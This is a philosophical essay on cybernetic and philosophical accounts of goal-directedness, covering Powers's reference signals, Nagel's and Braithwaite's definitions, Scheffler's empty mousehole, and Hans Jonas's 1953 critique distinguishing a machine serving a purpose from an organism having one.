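The missing-goal objection also has an answer that does not mention desires or beliefs. William Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, placed the goal inside the system, in the set value that engineers call the reference signal, such as the 20 degrees on a thermostat. Powers thought a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* had misled a generation of life scientists. It showed an "input" entering the feedback loop from outside, which they took for a sensory stimulus. The input was the reference signal, which engineers draw as coming from outside because people set it when they use the machine. In an organism, Powers argued, internal processes set it, and "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose".

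Powers also held that control systems control what they sense and not what they do. A simple version of his equations shows the difference. Let r be the reference value, p the sensed value and d a disturbance from outside. The system's output is G(r − p), where G measures how strongly it responds to an error, and p is the sum of the output and the disturbance. Solving for p gives:

p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

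Suppose a helmsman wants his compass to read 5 degrees east and G is 99. In calm weather the reading settles at 4.95 degrees. A wind that would by itself push the ship 10 degrees west lowers the reading only to 4.85, because the steering output rises from 4.95 to 14.85. The helmsman's steering changes a lot, which keeps what he sees almost constant. Henry Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, describes organisms in the same way, as collections of negative-feedback systems that control what they perceive.

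An observer can easily get the reference value wrong. Powers gives the example of a navigator who keeps the compass reading several degrees east of the intended course because he remembers that magnetic north deviates to the west. An observer who assumes the reading should match the course will see a persistent error where the navigator sees none. Similarly, if Taylor's bully means to stay one metre behind the man, an observer who thinks the bully is trying to hit him will conclude that he keeps falling a metre short.

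Powers's account fixes much of what Taylor criticised. A reference signal exists while the system is working, whether or not anything in the world matches it. The torpedo's goal becomes equal loudness at its two microphones, rather than the ship or its destruction. If the driver's brakes fail, he cannot correct the error, but his reference value stays the same.

Von Glasersfeld's answer in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, that past experience guides the search, works for bread but not so easily for the philosopher's stone, which nobody has ever seen. On Powers's account, the alchemist could compare whatever comes out of his furnace with a specification of the stone and keep trying until they match. But Powers's equations relate physical quantities, and neither the stone nor Scheffler's humility has an obvious quantity to measure. Powers would need to explain how a system compares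 what it senses with a description.

It also departs from the 1943 method of Rosenblueth and his co-authors, who left aside a system's inner organisation. Powers thought that an observer could infer a reference signal from the state that a system maintains against disturbances, but the signal itself is part of that organisation.

Finding the reference signal also does not settle whose goal it represents. Nine years before Powers's article, Rózsahegyi had already called this signal a machine's inner goal, because it represents the final state in advance and guides the machine without further human help. Her example is a ship's powered steering gear. When the helmsman turns the wheel, the gear produces one voltage for the wheel's position and another for the rudder's, and a motor turns the rudder until the difference is zero. But she thinks that explaining why the ship should hold that course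 requires referring to the people who use it. Nahas makes a more general objection to cybernetic accounts of purpose, that a goal must originate in an agent to whom one can ascribe it.

Powers rejected the complaint that control theory merely compares people to machines. The engineers who developed servomechanisms in the 1930s first had to study what human controllers did, and then built perception, comparison and action into their devices, so the machines imitated living things from the start. This history supports using control theory to study organisms, but copying the control loop did not give the machine a way to choose its own reference value. Powers himself says that people set the reference values of artificial systems.

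Hiding the reference value from the user does not make it the machine's own. If a manufacturer sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and seals the case, nobody in the house can change the setting, but the manufacturer still chose it. People also take goals from others. Powers describes an experimenter who wants a volunteer to keep a pointer on a mark. She shows him where to set his inner reference, and the experiment goes ahead if he complies. But the volunteer could decide to hold the pointer a little to one side of the mark, while nothing in the sealed thermostat could decide to change the 20-degree setting.

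## A cat at an empty mousehole: attempts to define goal-directedness without purpose

Taylor had complained that the 1943 definition of purpose relied on the idea of a goal without explaining it. Around the time of his dispute with the cyberneticians, several scientists and philosophers were looking for a stricter definition of goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that tends towards some outcome, using only causes and effects. A biologist could then say that a kidney or a bird pursues a goal without implying anything about minds, designers or causes in the future. Such a definition would leave open whether something that behaves this way also has a purpose of its own.

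These writers identified two features of such behaviour. Behaviour has plasticity if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes Gerd Sommerhoff's example of a rat that has learned where the food is in a maze. If an experimenter floods the maze, the rat swims to the food, using quite different movements from the ones it learned. Behaviour has persistence if it compensates for disturbances along the way, as when a falcon changes course because its prey has swerved.

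### Three definitions

Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) starts from the match between what a system does and the circumstances in which it does it. He called this match "directive correlation" and defined it using four things:

- CV, an earlier state of affairs, which he called the coenetic variable
- E, the circumstances at a later moment
- R, the system's response at that same moment
- G, the outcome that follows

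R is directively correlated with E, with respect to G, if two conditions hold. First, CV could have had other values, each of which would have changed both E and R, and each resulting pair would still have led to G. Second, mismatched pairs of E and R would not have led to G.

For a torpedo that steers by sound, CV is the ship's position when its propellers make a noise. That position affects where the ship is a moment later (E) and, through the torpedo's microphones, which way the torpedo turns (R). If the ship had been on the right instead of the left, the torpedo would have turned right and still hit it. A torpedo with its rudder jammed to the left might also hit a ship on its left, but it would have turned left wherever the ship was, so its turn is not directively correlated with the ship's position.

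The Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite defined plasticity in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He separated a system's initial state, e, from the "field conditions", f, which are all the conditions around it that affect what happens. Together, e and f determine a chain of events. For any goal Γ, Braithwaite called the set of field conditions under which the chain ends in Γ the "variancy", φ:

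φ = {f : e and f together lead to Γ}

Behaviour is plastic if φ has more than one member. The rat's behaviour is plastic because φ includes both the dry maze and the flooded one. But even a dropped stone meets this condition, since it reaches the ground both in still air and in a light wind. Braithwaite therefore treated plasticity as a matter of degree.

Ernest Nagel, who had dismissed final causes as superstition, published his own scheme in 1953 and developed it in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Tugby, in *Teleology*, a short book on ends and functions in nature, sets it out step by step. Suppose a system S is in a goal state G, and that whether it stays there depends on two of its parts, which are in states A₀ and B₀. If the first part changed to A₁ while the second stayed the same, S would leave G. Nagel called a change like this a primary variation. S is "directively organised"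 towards G if, for some range of primary variations, the second part also changes in a way that keeps S in G or brings it back:

(A₀, B₀) keeps S in G; (A₁, B₀) would take it out; (A₁, B₁) keeps it in

The definition does not specify how the second part compensates, so it covers both a thermostat and a mammal, although their mechanisms are very different.

### Body temperature in Nagel's scheme

Suppose G is a core body temperature between 36.5 and 37.5 degrees Celsius. A woman resting in a warm room produces and loses heat at 80 watts, so her temperature stays at 37 degrees. She then moves to a colder room, where her heat loss rises to 110 watts. This increase is the primary variation, and her shivering is the compensating change.

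| Heat loss | Heat production | Effect on her temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 80 watts | 80 watts | It stays at 37.0 degrees |
| 110 watts | 80 watts | It falls by about 0.44 degrees an hour |
| 110 watts | 110 watts | It stops falling |

Without shivering, she would lose 30 joules a second more than she produced, or 108,000 joules an hour. A 70-kilogram body cools by one degree for roughly every 245,000 joules it loses, so her temperature would leave the range after a little over an hour. If shivering closes the gap after ten minutes, she has lost 18,000 joules and cooled to about 36.93 degrees. She stays at that temperature as long as production matches loss. To get back to 37 degrees, she has to produce more than 110 watts for a while.

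Nagel also used the range of primary variations to measure how directively organised a system is. If shivering can raise her heat production to 400 watts, her body can offset losses of up to 400 watts. An animal of the same size that could produce only 200 watts would be less directively organised.

Nagel did not think that explaining behavior by its goal added any facts to explaining it by its causes. Someone who says "she shivers in order to stay warm" is emphasizing the result of the shivering rather than the nerves and muscles that produce it.

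### A ball in a bowl

A marble in a bowl seems to fit Nagel's scheme too, though hardly anyone would say that it has the goal of reaching the bottom. Its behaviour is plastic because it rolls back to the bottom from any side, and persistent because it does so again after every push. The push is the primary variation, and the force pulling the marble back is the compensation. Nagel realised that if the marble counted as goal-directed, so would almost everything that returns to equilibrium, and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

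He therefore added that the variables must be independent, or "orthogonal", so that the value of one at a given moment does not fix another's value at that moment. Tugby traces this condition to Sommerhoff. A marble in a bowl fails the condition because its position fixes the force pulling it back. If the bowl has a radius of 10 centimetres and the marble weighs 10 grams, that force is about 0.01 newtons one centimetre from the bottom and about 0.02 newtons at two centimetres. Heat loss, however, does not fix heat production. After an anaesthetist paralyses a patient's muscles with a drug, the patient can lose 110 watts of heat while producing only 80.

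The condition is hard to state so that it excludes only systems without goals. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests several versions on pendulums, which return to rest much as the marble does. One version requires at least two independent variables to govern the behaviour. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band passes, because its length varies with temperature and its weight does not. Another requires two independent forces to restore the goal state. A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes, because both gravity and magnetism pull it back.

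Requiring the two restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum. But it would also exclude one of Nagel's own examples of a goal-directed system, the one that keeps the water content of a mammal's blood near 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, each responding to the blood without coordinating with the other.

Nagel might instead require the corrections to be independent of the disturbances. That would exclude the shivering woman, because losing 110 watts makes her body produce 110 watts. To avoid this, Nagel made an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor. If an engineer disconnects it from the steam engine, its arms can be at any spread at any engine speed, so the match between spread and speed came from how the machine was built and not from a law of nature alone.

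Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble. If someone smashes the bowl and puts the marble on a flat table, it no longer rolls back when pushed. The curve of the bowl does for the marble what the linkage does for the engine. An upturned bowl would make a displaced marble roll further away, just as a linkage fitted backwards would make a fast engine go faster. Nagel's condition therefore doesn't distinguish the engine from the marble.

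Requiring negative feedback works better. The governor and the shivering woman each have something that detects error and controls a separate supply of energy, while the marble has no detector and no separate supply. Bedau argues that adding complexity to a pendulum would never give it a goal, even if it hung from a balloon over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, on a rubber band whose length depended on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. But nothing in this contraption detects and corrects the bob's position, so the example does not count against the feedback requirement. The requirement fits less well with Rosenblueth and Wiener's view, because by 1950 they had accepted that a compass needle turning north is purposeful, even though it has no separate supply of energy.

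Another option is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only slightly. Nagel and Braithwaite already allowed for degrees of goal-directedness. The marble returns only if it stays within the bowl, whereas a homing missile can follow its target for miles. This is consistent, but the definition then no longer separates things that have goals from things that do not.

Bedau thinks goal-directedness requires value, and the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl does no good to anything. If an animal had an organ of balance that worked like a marble in a bowl, the marble's return would be part of goal-directed behaviour, although the marble would move exactly as before. In his sense, something can be good only for a thing that has interests of its own. A plant has an interest in water. The whirlpool in an emptying bath also needs water to continue, but it has no interests. If he is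 right, how a thing moves does not determine whether it has a goal. His account also distinguishes a governor, whose regulation of speed benefits the people who use the engine, from a woodpecker, whose search for grubs benefits the woodpecker itself.

### The empty mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different difficulty in 1959 and developed it in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). A cat crouching at an empty mousehole seems to be trying to catch a mouse, but no mouse comes out. In Braithwaite's terms, the empty hole is a field condition that does not lead to Γ, so it lies outside the variancy. Lowell Nissen, a later critic, called Braithwaite's account a "trial and success" theory because it bases goals on behaviour that observers have seen succeed.

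Many goals are never reached. The hypothetical machine of 1943 swings more and more widely until it misses the light, yet the light still seems to be its goal. Taylor had already objected that a goal might not exist at all. Scheffler's example is harder to dismiss as a special case, because mice exist and cats often wait for them in vain.

Defining the cat's goal as whatever its behaviour would lead to under some possible conditions removes the requirement of success, but it gives the cat too many goals. The cat would end up with a mouse under some conditions and with cream under others, where a bowl is within reach. Each set of conditions of the second kind, in Scheffler's words, "determines a cream-attaining causal chain". The crouching cat would then have cream as a goal just as much as a mouse, and the same reasoning would add birds, sardines and anything else it would go after.

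Tugby points out that if having a goal just means behaving in a certain pattern, and the cat's pattern fits both the mouse and the cream, then nothing makes it true that the cat is waiting for one rather than the other. The problem is therefore more than a difficulty in finding out what the cat is after. Body temperature rarely raises this problem, because a healthy body is nearly always in the goal state, where an observer can measure it.

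### If a mouse had appeared

Andrew Woodfield, whose 1976 book is also called *Teleology*, considered how someone like Braithwaite might respond: the cat does not catch a mouse, but it might have caught one in other circumstances. He suggested the condition that the behaviour would have ended in Γ if there had been no obstacles, and he counted the absence of something essential, such as a mouse, as an obstacle. Nagel had sometimes written in the same way. He said, for example, that if more or less water had entered the blood, the kidneys or the muscles and skin would have adjusted their activity accordingly.

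A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in other circumstances. Under the simplest counterfactual definition, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, had a mouse appeared, the cat would have caught it, adjusting to its movements as necessary.

Tugby compares this with attempts to define dispositions, which are properties such as fragility and solubility that concern what a thing would do. One might define a live wire as one from which current would flow into a conductor that touched it. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device, the "electro-fink", that cuts off the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until a conductor touches it, but no current would flow if one did. Similarly, suppose that the moment a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer the cat salmon and it would forget the mouse. The cat is waiting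 for a mouse, even though it would not catch one that appeared.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to save the definition of dispositions in 1997 by adding that the object must keep the internal property that underlies the disposition. That rules out the electro-fink, which changes the wire. A similar clause for the cat would require it to stay in the same psychological and physical condition until it had caught the mouse, which rules out the salmon. But some interferences leave the object unchanged. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent it by absorbing radiation. Similarly, strange shadows might make a bird of prey miss every time, although it is still hunting to kill and nothing inside it has changed.

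The definition can also be met when the disposition is absent. Lewis imagined a polystyrene dish that is not fragile but makes a noise when struck. The noise annoys a man nearby so much that he tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but only because of him. Tugby treats Scheffler's bowl of cream as the same kind of case. If cream appeared, the cat would go after it persistently, but this does not show that the cat was crouching at the hole to get cream.

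Woodfield's clause about obstacles seems to deal with many of these examples, but it needs a definition of an obstacle. Nobody could list every event that might stop a cat from catching a mouse. If an obstacle is anything that prevents Γ, the clause means only that Γ would happen unless something stopped it, which is trivial. If an obstacle is anything that frustrates the cat's goal, the definition is circular. Scheffler's other example, a dog pawing at the door of a cave, raises the same difficulty. If the door opened, the dog might feel the cold outside and decide to stay. One can add that the dog would leave provided its goal did not change, but that uses the idea of a goal to define a goal.

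Tugby also asks what would make such a counterfactual true. A natural answer is that the cat would have pounced because it was after a mouse. If so, the goal explains the counterfactual and cannot consist in it.

### Goal-directedness as a power

After similar failures, many philosophers gave up trying to define dispositions in other terms and concluded that they are real, irreducible properties, which they call powers. A sugar lump has the power to dissolve even if it never touches water. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may also be a power, one that belongs to complex systems that can bring about an outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles. The cat would have a power directed at catching mice even if no mouse ever came, and the counterfactuals would be signs of this power without constituting it.

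Supporters of powers disagree about what it means for a power to be "directed" at something. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about a thing that does not exist. Others describe it as a relation between two properties, such as solubility and dissolving, and still others take it to be a basic fact with no further explanation. Tugby leaves the choice open and admits two other difficulties. It is unclear how anything could have a power to reach an impossible goal, such as the alchemist's. And if a power needs only a little plasticity and persistence to count as goal-directed, nearly every power will count.

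A reductionist thinks that facts about goals are nothing over and above ordinary physical facts. One reductionist reply is that the cat's brain and muscles make the counterfactuals true, just as the structure of sugar explains why it dissolves. On this view, "it would have pounced because it was after a mouse" is a short way of referring to a state of the cat's nervous system. Tugby accepts that lower-level powers may underlie the cat's power but denies that this reduces it to them. He and the reductionist then disagree about whether anything remains to be explained once the physiology is known.

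The reductionist can also use more than one counterfactual to tell whether the cat is after a mouse or cream. The cat would presumably leave if someone blocked the hole or removed every trace of mice, but it would stay if someone emptied the cream jug in the kitchen. Its crouching depends on signs of mice, not signs of cream. These tests do not yield a definition without exceptions, since an interfering owner could spoil any of them. But a believer in powers would have to use the same tests to find out which power the cat has, so the theory of powers gives no better way of identifying the goal.

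The most promising reply is to look inside the system. In 1979 the philosopher Frederick Adams proposed that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, as the position of a thermostat's dial represents 20 degrees even if the furnace is broken. This is close to Powers's reference signal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, also suggests appealing to inner representations of the goal, which need not be conscious. He thinks that behaviour leaves the goal heavily underdetermined and that it is better to "simply abandon the behaviorist pretence". He is less sure that the idea covers every process biologists have called goal-directed, because it is controversial to say that a tadpole's genes represent a frog.

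Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. He adds that representing something absent may itself be a kind of directedness, so a theory that relies on it may not have removed teleology. The reductionist therefore also has to explain representation in physical terms. Even if that explanation succeeds, this reply, like Powers's, gives up the behaviouristic method of 1943.

### From goals to functions and back

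By the 1970s the study of goals was attracting less interest. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that critics of cybernetics had attacked its behaviourism, while both sides accepted the idea of feedback more or less on intuition. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) noted that terms such as "goal" and "purpose" had received little attention in recent years, and quoted a complaint that scholars were colluding to avoid embarrassing questions. Nagel returned to the subject in lectures in 1977, but by then many philosophers had turned to the study of functions.

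A function is not the same as a goal. Okasha points out that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers do not do anything by themselves. Even when a behaviour has both a function and a goal, they can differ. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Experiments with lamps show that they keep the light around them roughly constant, which Wright called their goal. He thought the function of the movement was to provide a steady supply of oxygen, though Okasha thinks avoiding predators is more likely.

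Okasha gives several reasons for the change. Cybernetics had become less prominent, and the attempts to define goal-directedness had run into trouble. Biologists also talk about functions all the time but seldom use the term "goal-directed", so philosophers who wanted to analyse the language of science chose functions. Failure is also much less of a problem for an account of functions than it was for Braithwaite. If natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood, a defective heart that has never pumped still has that function.

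Interest in goals has since revived, partly because some philosophers use them to explain functions. Tugby argues, and Nagel also seems to have held, that a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of the whole system. The kidney's function, for example, is to help keep the blood's water content steady. This account of functions is incomplete without a theory of goals. The growing acceptance of powers has also made philosophers more willing to treat directedness as a real feature of nature, and computer scientists now have their own reasons to measure it in software.

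Some of the new work returns to the ideas of the 1950s. Braithwaite introduced plasticity to make teleology scientifically respectable, but Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, uses it to define a kind of teleology that most physicalists would deny exists. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, explain plasticity and persistence by a larger "field" that surrounds a thing and directs it. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound spreading from the ship, which can guide the torpedo from many starting points and bring it back when it strays. For a cell in an embryo, it may be a chemical gradient. Since fields can direct both living and non-living things, they reject a sharp division between the two in the pursuit of goals.

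## A torpedo with a pilot: Hans Jonas's critique of 1953

Hans Jonas drew the sharp line between living things and machines that McShea and Babcock reject. In his view, an animal has purposes, while a torpedo, however well it steers, only serves the purposes of the people who launch it. He argued this in a paper he read at the New School for Social Research in New York in January 1953, three months before the last Macy conference. The school's journal, *Social Research*, printed it that year as "A Critique of Cybernetics", and Jonas reprinted it in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966).

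Jonas (1903–1993) came from a German-Jewish family and studied under the philosophers Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger. According to the New School's *Hans Jonas*, he had settled in Jerusalem by 1934, fought in the British Army's Jewish Brigade during the war and left for Canada in 1949. He joined the New School's faculty in 1955. Farrell (2010), in *Deriving “Ought” from “Is”*, finds his philosophy of life already taking shape in wartime letters to his wife, where he wrote about hunger and how precariously living things stay alive. In Canada he met the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who Nahas thinks probably introduced him to cybernetics. The editor's notes to Blumenberg and Jonas (2022), *Briefwechsel 1954-1978*, record that Jonas contributed to a printed discussion of Bertalanffy's general system theory in 1951. That year he also wrote that mathematics could not decide between mechanism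 and teleology, because the question was metaphysical.

Cyberneticians were then promising a lot. In September 1952 Warren McCulloch, chairman of the Macy conferences, spoke in New York to a conference on science, philosophy and religion. In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* (McCulloch, 1952), he argued that the physical sciences had not been designed to deal with thoughtful or communicative behaviour, but that two new sciences, one of them information theory, could at last state the problems.

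Jonas took such promises seriously. He wrote that a scheme covering matter and mind in the same terms would be the first since Aristotelianism, and that it would close the gap René Descartes had opened between thinking things and extended things. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, points out that Jonas was content to let specialists judge cybernetics as a science of signals and control. Jonas was criticizing the claim that it also explained purpose.

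### Death as a goal

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had defined a goal as a "final condition" in which an object reaches a definite correlation with something else. Taylor had already attacked that phrase, as Rosenblueth and Wiener acknowledged in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). Jonas argued that the definition would make death the goal of life, since every organism ends up dead. The second law of thermodynamics implies that an isolated system changes until its entropy, roughly a measure of how far its energy has spread out, reaches a maximum, so maximum entropy would be the goal of everything. The word "end" can mean either the last stage of a process or its purpose, and the definition mentions only the last stage.

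A cooling cup of tea is a smaller example of the same point. Nobody thinks that tea at 80 degrees in a room at 20 is trying to reach room temperature, yet it cools until it matches the room, which is a definite correlation with another object. It even counts as active in the 1943 sense, because the energy it gives off is its own. A quarter of a litre gives off about 63,000 joules as it cools. The tea's entropy falls by about 195 joules per degree and the room's rises by about 214, so the total rises by about 19, and the tea never warms itself again.

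"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" has one defence, because it calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and nobody interprets cooling that way. But then the observer must decide which behaviour is purposeful, and the definition does not explain how.

Their narrower definition of teleological behaviour, as behaviour controlled by negative feedback, does better because it doesn't count death as a goal. An animal's feedback works against its death. Hunger drives a half-starved cat to eat, which takes it further from death, and nothing in the cat corrects this change by starving it again. Nagel's definition excludes death as a goal for the same reason.

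The tea is harder to exclude. Every few minutes it loses perhaps a tenth of its remaining difference from room temperature, so a difference of 60 degrees shrinks to 54 and then to 48.6. A machine that corrects a tenth of its remaining error at each step follows the same numbers. The tea is excluded, like the marble in the bowl, because nothing in it detects an error and acts on it. Jonas's objection therefore defeats the wording about final conditions, but not a definition that requires detection and correction.

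Jonas also thought that the examples in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" relied on human purposes. The paper denies that a clock moves towards any final condition. But a wound clock does have one, since its spring runs down and its hands stop. People do not count this as the clock's goal because they want clocks to keep going. A feedback theorist can exclude the clock without referring to anybody's wishes, since nothing in it corrects its course towards stopping. But the definition the paper uses at that point does not exclude it.

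The patient with purpose tremor is a better example for Jonas. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that when his water spills "the purpose will not be fulfilled", and they compared him with a machine "designed with the purpose of" hitting a moving light. A wild swing is a failure only in relation to an aim, and a record of outputs doesn't include one. The patient has an aim because he wants a drink, but the machine's aim comes from the engineer.

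An engineer could reply that the machine contains its own standard. If its controls compare the light on its two sides and the difference keeps growing, it is failing by that standard whether or not anyone is watching. This is a fair reply, and it means the machine can err in a way that a stone cannot. Jonas can still say that the error is not a misfortune for the machine, which is no worse off for missing the light. The patient, however, goes thirsty, and he may try holding the glass in both hands or ask for a straw.

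The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem, whom Nahas groups with Jonas among the continental critics of cybernetics, made a similar distinction. He held that medicine exists because people feel ill, and that nobody is ill merely because a doctor has measured a departure from the average. He also wrote that "there is no mechanical pathology". A car with faulty steering is dangerous to its driver, but the fault is not bad for the car unless the car has some good of its own. Bedau's account of goals needs the same addition. The feedback definition provides a standard of error but does not explain why meeting that standard should matter to the thing that has it.

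### Messages and forces

Jonas conceded that a torpedo differs from a falling stone, because a message steers the torpedo whereas a force pulls the stone. A force such as a magnet's supplies both the energy that moves a nail and the direction of its motion. A torpedo gets its energy from its motor, and the sound of the target ship determines only which way the rudder turns.

The sound a torpedo detects has far less power than the motor that moves it. Suppose a ship's propellers give off one watt of sound equally in all directions. At 100 metres, the sound has spread over a sphere of about 126,000 square metres, so a microphone with a face of ten square centimetres picks up about eight billionths of a watt. The torpedo's motor supplies several thousand watts.

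A message can also mislead. A loudspeaker playing recorded propeller noise could draw the torpedo away from the ship, but nobody can deceive a nail, because it only moves as forces push or pull it. Jonas's concession therefore implies that the torpedo has something in common with an animal that follows a false scent.

Jonas denied that responding to a message in this way amounts to having a purpose. When a man wants a drink, feedback explains how he gets the glass to his mouth, but Jonas thought it left out the need or interest that makes him reach for the water and not for the ink bottle beside it. On Sachs's reading, Jonas held that feedback is at best necessary for purpose but never sufficient.

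Feedback may not even be necessary for purpose, since anyone who thinks that snakes have purposes will count a snake's strike at a frog as purposive, even though the snake doesn't correct the strike once it has begun.

Jonas distrusted the vocabulary too. He called the terminology of cybernetics "intentionally ambiguous and metaphorical", and complained that it let people easily transfer ideas back and forth between a machine and its maker. For example, people ordinarily send a "message" to somebody who can understand it, but the ship's crew did not mean to send the torpedo anything. The word is harmless if it means only a weak signal that controls a stronger flow of energy, which is all that Jonas's concession requires, but it becomes misleading when someone concludes from it that the torpedo has learned where the ship is and wants to go there.

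A cybernetician could object that the want, which Jonas placed outside the feedback loop, is itself another feedback loop. When a person's blood becomes one or two per cent more concentrated than usual, cells in the brain respond and she gets thirsty. She drinks, the concentration falls and the thirst goes away. On this account, she stops after two glasses for much the same reason that a furnace stops at 20 degrees.

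This is the most serious difficulty for his second argument, because he could not just cite thirst as something that feedback leaves out. His best answer is that the loop regulating thirst helps to keep the woman alive, whereas a torpedo's steering does nothing to preserve the torpedo, which would last longer if nobody switched it on. Adding a second loop, such as one that slows the motor when the battery runs low, would make the torpedo behave more like an animal but would not by itself make anything matter to it. Jonas ended his essay by claiming that this difference is fundamental, since living things must keep acting to exist.

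### The pilot and the regulator

If the torpedo has a purpose, we should be able to say what has it. Jonas considered the parts. A microphone responds to sound, and a motor turns the rudder when current reaches it. Neither has the purpose of hitting a ship, so the purpose would have to belong to the whole, or in Jonas's words to "the receptor plus the effector plus the coupling" and the way they are organised.

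He then imagined a human pilot in the torpedo, who listens to the microphones through headphones and works the rudder with a lever. The microphones, rudder and hull are unchanged. Here the purpose clearly belongs to the pilot, who wants to hit the ship and uses the torpedo to do it. Jonas denied that man and machine merge "into one purposive whole", even if instruments do much of the sensing and moving for the man.

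Suppose engineers replace the pilot with an automatic regulator that connects the microphones to the rudder. Only the pilot had the purpose when he was steering, and the regulator is just another mechanical part. Jonas saw nothing in the replacement that could give the torpedo as a whole a purpose, so he concluded that the automatic torpedo has none of its own.

Searching the parts for a purpose seems to fail for brains as well. No neuron in the pilot's head has the purpose of sinking a ship; each one only fires or does not fire in response to signals from other cells. If a thing could have a purpose only by containing a part that had it, that part would need a purposeful part of its own, and so on without end. Jonas has to allow that a whole can have a purpose its parts lack, because otherwise the pilot would have none.

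He can allow this and still ask why the pilot counts as one whole and the manned torpedo does not. Part of the answer is that if the pilot climbed out, he would still want to sink the ship, while the empty torpedo would drift. But a regulator removed from its torpedo wants nothing, and the torpedo cannot follow a ship without it. A cybernetician could therefore consistently say that the purpose belongs to the pilot alone in the manned torpedo, but to the regulator and torpedo together in the automatic one. Similarly, a householder who works his furnace by hand keeps the house warm himself, whereas a thermostat and a furnace keep it warm together.

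Jonas therefore needs a reason to treat organisms as a special kind of whole. Sachs reports that Jonas appealed to entropy, arguing that the regulator can no more resist its own decay than the hull can. A pilot's body repairs itself, while the regulator wears out and someone has to replace it. This difference is real, but it comes from Jonas's theory of life and not from the example of the pilot.

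Swapping the pilot and the regulator also fails to settle whether a machine can have a purpose, because the conclusion depends on a prior view of what the human contributed. Rosenblueth and Wiener had made the same swap in 1950, in their example of a driver who meant to kill someone with his car. They inferred that a machine could have a purpose, while Jonas inferred the opposite because he started from a different view of the human's part.

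Rosenblueth and Wiener assumed that purpose is like arithmetic, which still gets done when a shop replaces its clerk with an adding machine. Jonas assumed that it is like grief, which a wax figure does not feel even if it takes a mourner's place and bows its head at the right moments. Calling the regulator a mere mechanical part does not settle the dispute, which is about whether mechanical parts in the right arrangement can have a purpose.

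A change to the example gives Jonas a better argument. Suppose the engineers install the regulator but leave the pilot in his seat, with the lever disconnected. Whether he still wants to hit the ship or loses his nerve and wants to miss it, the torpedo will steer the same course. The pilot's wanting no longer affects the steering, and the engineers copied only the steering. This supports Jonas's view that a description of inputs and outputs already takes for granted a purpose "interposed between them".

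The example of the passenger does not completely settle the matter, because a cybernetician could say that the torpedo lacks the pilot's purpose but has a simpler one of its own, just as two people in a boat may want to go to different places. Jonas would then have to explain what the torpedo lacks that even a simple purpose requires. His conclusion also applies only to devices that copy just the pilot's steering. If engineers could build one that also reproduced the pilot's fear, loyalty to his crew and wish to get home, it would be much less obvious that they had left out what made the purpose his.

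### Serving a purpose and having one

Jonas agreed that a cybernetic description can fit a pilot who is following orders. Suppose a commander radios "ten degrees left" and the pilot complies. The commander may treat him as a robot and consider only how quickly and accurately he responds. Wiener and Bigelow had treated the anti-aircraft gunner in much this way when they modelled him as part of a self-correcting machine.

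This description leaves out the pilot's own wishes, but there is still a purpose, which now belongs to the commander. If he is also following orders, it belongs to an admiral, and if the admiral is too, to a government. Putting another self-correcting device at each step would never explain why anyone wanted the ship sunk. Nahas interprets this as a regress that only an account of human purposes can stop. For Jonas, it stops at people's "ultimate concerns; the ends by which we live".

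This is the source of his distinction between "serving a purpose" and "having purpose". A thing serves a purpose when it helps bring about what somebody wants, and it has a purpose when it wants or needs something itself. The pilot serves the commander's purpose, but he also has purposes of his own, such as doing his duty, winning promotion or coming back alive. The commander can ignore these while planning the attack, but the pilot still has them.

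Serving a purpose is a relation to someone else, so a torpedo can stop serving one without changing at all. If the war ends while the torpedo is running and the commander no longer wants the ship sunk, it keeps the same course with the same rudder movements. Having a purpose, by contrast, is a fact about the thing itself. The pilot's desire to survive, for example, does not depend on what the commander wants.

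Something can also have a purpose without serving one. Farrell explains that for Jonas, life began by accident and serves no purpose, but still has the purpose of surviving and thriving. A wild cat hunting for itself need not be useful to anybody. This is the same distinction as the older one between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose, and it explains how Jonas could deny that the torpedo has an intrinsic purpose without disputing the 1943 account of how it steers.

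Canguilhem thought that automatic machines made this dependence easy to forget. In a 1947 lecture he argued that when people worked every machine by hand, they could see that a pulley was an extension of the human body. Once machines had their own store of energy, they seemed to act for themselves. He later wrote that building servomechanisms "displaces the relationship of man to machine but does not alter its sense". He even said that machines have more purpose than organisms because each machine is rigidly suited to one job, which in Jonas's terms means only that machines serve their purposes more narrowly.

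A defender of feedback can accept the regress but give a different explanation of how it ends. In Powers's account, people set a machine's reference values, while an organism's are set by processes inside it. Having a purpose might then mean having a reference value that nobody else has set, and the commander would differ from the torpedo only in where that value comes from.

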